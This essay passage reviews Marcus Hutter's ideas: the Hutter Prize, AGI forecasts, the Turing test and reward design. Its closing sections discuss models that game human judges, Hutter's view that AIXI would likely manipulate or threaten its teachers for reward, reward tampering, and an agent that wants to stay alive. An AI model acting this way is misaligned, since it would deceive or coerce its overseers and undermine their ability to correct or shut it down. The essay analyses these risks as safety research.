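Hutter also writes that if a program could compress enwik9 better than a human, most people would agree that it was AGI. Nobody knows how well a human could compress it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the information in English text at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which would make enwik9 between 75 and about 160 megabytes. Every program in the table beats the upper figure, and none is close to AGI. So either people are much better predictors than the upper figure implies, or beating them at this task is not enough for AGI.

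### The price of a large model

DeepMind's Chinchilla model would beat Ivanov's record by 17 per cent if its own size did not count. But its 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 times as much space as the original file and 14 times the memory limit. Even a model that predicted every character perfectly would have to fit into 99.4 megabytes to win, enough for about 50 million parameters of that size.

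A large model can save enough space to make up for its own size only on a much larger text. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival but saves 0.01 bits per byte. It would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up the difference. By the same arithmetic, Chinchilla would overtake Ivanov's program after about 8 terabytes of similar text, or 8,000 files the size of enwik9.

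A network can avoid this problem by learning as it compresses, but that takes more computing power than the Prize allows. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file with no limits on time, memory or hardware, and no prize money. It counts the archive and the decompressor but not the compressor. In March 2026 nncp led with a total of 107,261,318 bytes. It uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A large mixing program, cmix, was second with 108,244,767 bytes, and the Prize's record holder at the time, fx2-cmix, was third.

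In September 2026 a Transformer from the company Tufa Labs achieved a smaller total, 105,388,353 bytes. *tufazip* (He, 2026) explains how a network with 163 million parameters fits into that total. He first trained a much smaller, two-layer network and compressed it to 4.33 megabytes. The program copies the two layers into twelve, which then learn separately as the program processes the file, so the only network the package has to include is the 4.33-megabyte one. Compressing or decompressing the file takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026).

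Compressors that use only a neural network have since lost the lead. Downing reports that by late November a dozen hybrid compressors had better scores than tufazip. The total for Ivanov's Prize entry is also about 5 megabytes smaller than tufazip's, even though it includes the compressor and the entry had to run without a GPU. At this scale, good engineering on an ordinary processor can still beat a Transformer with far more computing power.

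### Has the Prize helped AI research?

Fridman said in his introduction that he hoped the Prize would spark ideas on the path to AGI. Gwern considers the theory sound but finds that the Prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after 20 years. In Gwern's view, the winning entries resemble feats of low-level programming more than the research that led to language models. Gwern suggests that the Prize's most lasting contribution may be its two files, which other researchers use as convenient tests. *Language Modeling Is Compression*, for example, used enwik9.

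Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, replies that the winners have modelled language by predicting what comes next since 2006, long before this became fashionable. That is true and shows that the organisers were early, but it doesn't show that anyone followed them. The LSTM and the Transformer came from mainstream research and were only later used in compressors.

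The organisers have a better argument for the limits themselves. Hutter does not want to reward whoever can afford the most computing, and he thinks a contest can identify a better algorithm in 100 hours as well as in 10,000. He excludes GPUs because they favour calculations that split into many identical steps over other approaches. Bowery calls this avoiding the "hardware lottery", the AI researcher Sara Hooker's term for the way existing machines determine which ideas succeed.

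This defence works only if the algorithms that are best on a small budget are also best, or at least useful, on a large one. The history of language models gives little support for that. Their great advantage is that they keep improving with more data and computing, which cannot be measured in a contest limited to one gigabyte of text and two days on a laptop. Hutter says he would be thrilled to see a winning algorithm excel at some AI task when given a thousand times the resources, but no winner is known to have done so.

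A tight size limit does not necessarily put off AI researchers, however. *Parameter Golf* describes a contest OpenAI launched in March 2026 to train the best language model that fits into 16 million bytes, with ten minutes of training on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. At its busiest, the contest drew hundreds of submissions a day, many of them made with AI agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Its size limit was much tighter than the Hutter Prize's, but entrants could use the hardware and methods of their field. This suggests that the Prize's ban on GPUs has done more than its penalty for size to keep such researchers away.

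Fridman's hope has therefore not come true so far. Hutter was right to bet on prediction as a training objective, and companies later spent billions on it, but they did not get the idea or the methods from the Prize's winners.

### Predicting text that does not exist yet

Gwern proposes to replace the penalty for size with a different safeguard against memorisation. Entrants could train a model of any size on all of Wikipedia and submit it. The organisers would then run it, with a fixed computing budget, on later Wikipedia edits. Entrants could not store the answers in the model because those edits would not exist when they submitted it. The task would also require some knowledge of the world, such as which facts are about to go out of date.

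Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and would get credit only for improving on them. If the champion gives the next word a probability of 0.25, encoding the word takes 2 bits. An entrant that gives it a probability of 0.5 needs only 1 bit and gets credit for the bit it saves. An entrant that copies the champion's predictions gets no credit, regardless of the entrant's size.

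In his FAQ, Hutter objects to separate test texts in general because they may overlap with the training data, and even a secret text may leak. Testing on future edits would prevent leaks but only reduce overlap, because new passages in Wikipedia often draw on books and news reports that a large model may already have been trained on. Much of the other new text would depend on elections, deaths and football results that no model could predict. The proposal would still test modern AI better than the present contest does, since it would admit the models that matter. But it would give up the fixed target, which lets anyone rerun an old winner and compare it with a new one to the byte.

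## How and when Hutter expected AGI to arrive

When Fridman asked on his podcast whether machines could be intelligent, Hutter replied that "we are sort of getting there" and pointed to self-driving cars, speech recognition and programs that play Go and chess. He said machines were already intelligent on a small scale, but couldn't yet handle the wide range of environments that his definition of intelligence requires. He didn't say how long it would take them to get there, though he badly wanted to see it happen. He described his own reward function as finding an AGI and building it. He said he would choose AGI over a physical theory of everything because he could then ask the AGI for the theory.

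### The dates he gave elsewhere

AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts, does credit Hutter with a date. Its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes his paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), with a prediction of "not much later than the 2030s". The date comes from a passage that explains why people had become optimistic. They believed that a single computer would match the raw power of a human brain in 20 to 30 years (2032 to 2042, counting from 2012), and that software would not be far behind.

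But Hutter was describing a belief that, judging by the rest of the paper, he did not fully share. Under the heading "Personal Remarks" he discusses consciousness and which futures are desirable, but not timing. He writes that he shares the opinions of the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought human-level AI more likely than not this century and was sceptical of forecasts based on hardware. Hutter's own prediction is only that this century "may witness a technological explosion". He also writes that AGI could be "far distant", because progress in AI may have come mostly from faster machines and speed may not be the same as intelligence, though he admits that this involves "a lot of ifs".

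He was more definite three years later. According to the Art Bell Archive (2015), Hutter told Bell, an American radio host, that human-level AGI was 20 to 30 years away, which means 2035 to 2045. He did not know whether versatile robots or superintelligent algorithms would come first. The archive summarises Bell's programmes, so Hutter's own words may have been more guarded.

His estimate was fairly early for its time. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) cite one survey with medians between 2040 and 2050 and another with a median of 2061, although the second was about when AI would outdo human workers at every task. They found little consensus but considered AGI within the next few decades "a distinct possibility".

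Hutter has since written more about what AGI can do than about when it will arrive. In 2026 he published *Job-Less Utopia*, a book on its economic effects. A critical review of the book quotes his claim that AGI and robotics will "eventually" separate economic output from human labour. He proposes a basic income that governments would introduce in three phases. The seller's description, reproduced in *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, mentions "automation triggers" written into law in advance, so the policy would not depend on correctly predicting when AGI will arrive.

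### The hardware arrived early

The 2012 paper puts the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. Researchers had reached such estimates by counting neurons and synapses, by scaling up simulations of small pieces of brain, and by comparing speech recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles sound. A good desktop processor in 2012 could do about 10¹¹. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as the paper assumes, desktop processors would reach the lower figure in 20 years and the higher one in 25.

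A single graphics processor reached the lower estimate ten years early, counting 16-bit operations. These are too imprecise for much scientific work but good enough for neural networks. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ of them a second, and the newer B200 performs more than twice as many.

The estimate covers only the computation needed to run a brain, however, and someone still has to find the program. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second performs 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ in its first 30 years. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take one H100 more than 600 years even at full speed, so OpenAI used thousands of chips at once. The power of a single computer was therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive, and the number of chips a company could afford to connect mattered more.

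### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, Hutter's former doctoral student and co-author, has been much more willing to name a year. In 2009 he gave 2028 as the expected date for human-level AI. He repeated the forecast at the end of 2011, with 2025 as the most likely year. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* reports that he later told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50–50 chance of AGI by 2028.

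Legg's predicted year has hardly changed, but his target has become more specific. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. He expected full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

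Legg's forecast looks better than Hutter's forecast of 2035 to 2045, but it is hard to say when either forecast has come true if an AI does some things brilliantly and others badly.

### What Hutter expected to happen next

Most of the 2012 paper is about what happens after AGI. Hutter considered one argument for runaway progress the most compelling. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter expected the laws of physics to prevent a literal infinity, but thought the result could still be dramatic.

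Hutter's main point was that faster thinking isn't necessarily better thinking. If a society of simulated people and their whole world ran a thousand times faster, they would notice only that the world outside had slowed down. Outside observers would see activity too fast to follow, and it might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information does. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without anyone being able to recognise it.

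His definition of intelligence also has a maximum, which is AIXI's score. Hutter used chess to show that progress toward a maximum can look like a slowdown or an explosion, depending on the scale. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Its progress is slowing down on this scale. But if we measure the program by $1/(1-I)$, where $I$ is its score, the results are 10, 100 and 1,000, and its progress seems to explode. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible for chess. He wasn't sure about the real world, because a tiny advantage might decide which of two near-perfect agents wins everything.

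He also expected the value of an individual life to fall once people could copy minds cheaply. He wrote that governments would stop paying his salary when a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free.

### What AlphaZero was told

Hutter's favourite example of progress was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He told Fridman that it rediscovered the famous chess openings within four hours, and he was pleased that it favoured the Queen's Gambit, which he likes. He also said, wrongly, that its makers "don't feed them the rules of the game". DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, and the program used them to work out which positions its moves would lead to. He was right that it had no opening books or endgame tables.

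His description better fits MuZero, which DeepMind had presented three months before the interview. MuZero learns its own model of how a game unfolds and uses it to plan. It matched AlphaZero at chess and did slightly better at Go. AlphaZero showed how far planning and practice can go when the rules are known, which they seldom are outside games. The difference matters for Hutter's theory because AIXI, like MuZero, has to learn how its environment works before it can plan.

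### An hour with a chatbot

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Hutter thought the test was better than its reputation. Some critics call it too hard, because the machine has to fake being human as well as be intelligent, and others call it too easy, because the machine might only fake intelligence. Hutter didn't think the second complaint was a big problem, and said he would be "truly impressed" by a bot that could fool someone for an hour, or perhaps a day. His own objection was that the test doesn't show researchers how to build such a machine, whereas a mathematical definition gives them something to analyse and aim at.

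Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a shorter version, described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games, more often than they picked the real person. The researchers had told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, its rate fell to 36 per cent.

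The model was equally capable in both conditions, so the gap supports the complaint that the test rewards acting. It is weaker evidence about Hutter's own standard, because a judge with an hour instead of five minutes has more time to catch contradictions or ask for something no person could do so quickly. The five-minute result would still have been remarkable in 2020, when Hutter's examples of impressive chatbots were Mitsuku, a repeat winner of an annual Turing-test contest, and Google's new Meena.

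### A body, or at least a world

Fridman asked what it would take to build AGI, and whether it would need a body. Hutter answered yes and no. He considered a physical robot "more of a distraction" because focusing on one confuses the body with the mind, although industry would need robots for other reasons. But he thought the most promising approach was an agent that learns by acting in an environment, possibly a 3D world like those in computer games. He said an agent that had never experienced even a simulated space would probably struggle to understand what people mean by objects being on top of each other.

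Legg had similar expectations. In about 2011 he said that AGI would be close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding from one game to another. Everitt and colleagues mention an alternative from the researcher David Jilk, who proposed watching for a command of concepts and language, because an AGI would need these to use human knowledge.

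The leading models learned first from text, and later from images and other data as well. They became useful for a huge range of work without starting out in a simulated world. Hutter was right that AGI research could make great progress without robots, but the approach he thought most promising did not produce the most general systems.

Simulated worlds later returned as a way to add 3D experience to a model that already had knowledge of language. In 2025 DeepMind presented SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D games and uses the company's language model Gemini to understand instructions and reason about what to do. Google's SayCan had already combined a language model with a real robot in 2022. The language model suggested the next step, and a second system, which had learned from practice, estimated whether the robot could carry it out. The need for that second system supports Hutter's view that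 practice in a world teaches things that descriptions don't.

### A mathematician in its own world

Hutter made an exception for mathematics. An agent that only has to prove theorems must reason in very abstract spaces, and he thought putting it in a 3D world might even be harmful. It might do better in an environment "which it creates itself".

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, came close to this. Its developers used a language model to turn about a million problems into some 80 million statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the proofs that Lean verified. When it faced an especially hard problem, it generated many variations and practised on those first. People supplied Lean and the original problems,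 but the system generated much of its own training material.

By 2026, AI had moved from competition problems to research. OpenAI's perplexity record, for example, includes a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

It is less clear that models for mathematics and agents for 3D worlds need to be trained separately. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the model family behind SIMA 2, solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems in ordinary language instead of Lean. A proper test of Hutter's worry would compare two copies of a model, one trained in 3D worlds and one not. But nothing so far suggests that a model has to specialize in mathematics to be good at it.

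### Who hands out the rewards

Mathematics suits this kind of training partly because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Most tasks have no such check. Hutter illustrated the problem with a lift controller. If the designer penalises the time people spend waiting for the lift, it picks everyone up and never lets them out. If the designer also penalises the time spent inside, the lift stops going to the top floor, because the trip isn't worth it on average.

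Hutter thought that the owner of a household robot should provide its rewards, praising it for clean dishes and punishing it for dirty ones, much as one trains a child. He expected this method to work reasonably well while the robot was below human level, apart from mistakes like those with the lift. Near human level the method would become "critical", just as rewards become less effective with older children.

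AI companies adopted a version of this method. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. This made chatbots much more helpful, as Hutter would have expected. It also rewarded models for pleasing the judge rather than doing the job, and a bad answer can more easily please the judge when the work is too difficult for the judge to check.

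Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method, had given a similar warning in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would become very good at reaching goals that people can measure, and that these goals would drift away from what people want. A system might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. But Hutter's threshold was probably too simple. The lift in his own example goes wrong without any intelligence, so the outcome depends on whether the person giving the reward can tell good work from bad.

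Hutter had considered more serious forms of cheating long before the interview. In 2012 he asked whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward, and answered "Likely yes". He thought it would probably not tamper with its own reward system, which he compared to taking drugs, because dying early would deprive it of future reward. By 2024 he was less reassuring, and in a keynote reproduced in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* he gave such tampering as an example of how a superintelligent agent could fail.

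One of the remedies he described is to make every reward negative. An agent that has stopped running receives zero, which is better than any reward it could get by running. A weak agent can't arrange its own shutdown, so it works well to keep its losses small, while a superhuman agent could arrange it and would prefer to. The designer doesn't need a tripwire that the agent might learn to avoid. But the scheme depends on the agent treating shutdown as worth exactly zero, and an agent that wants to make sure it stays off might do damage before shutting down.

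Hutter also told Fridman about an agent that needs no rewards from people. His colleague Laurent Orseau modified AIXI so that its reward is the amount it learns. If the agent gives each possible explanation $i$ of the world a probability $p_i$ before an observation and $q_i$ after it, the reward is

$$\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If the agent considers two explanations, with probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, an observation that rules out the unlikely one gives it a reward of 0.17 bits, and one that rules out the likely one gives it 3.17 bits. An early version of the agent would have watched white noise on a television for ever, because every new picture was a surprise. With this formula it stops watching, because noise that it already knows to be random doesn't change its beliefs.

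Hutter called the result, in a sense, the optimal scientist. He proposed it for a new species of intelligent beings that people might send to another planet, not for a household robot. He described the agent as "completely autonomous of us". It would want to stay alive to keep learning, and it might build helpers to gather more information.
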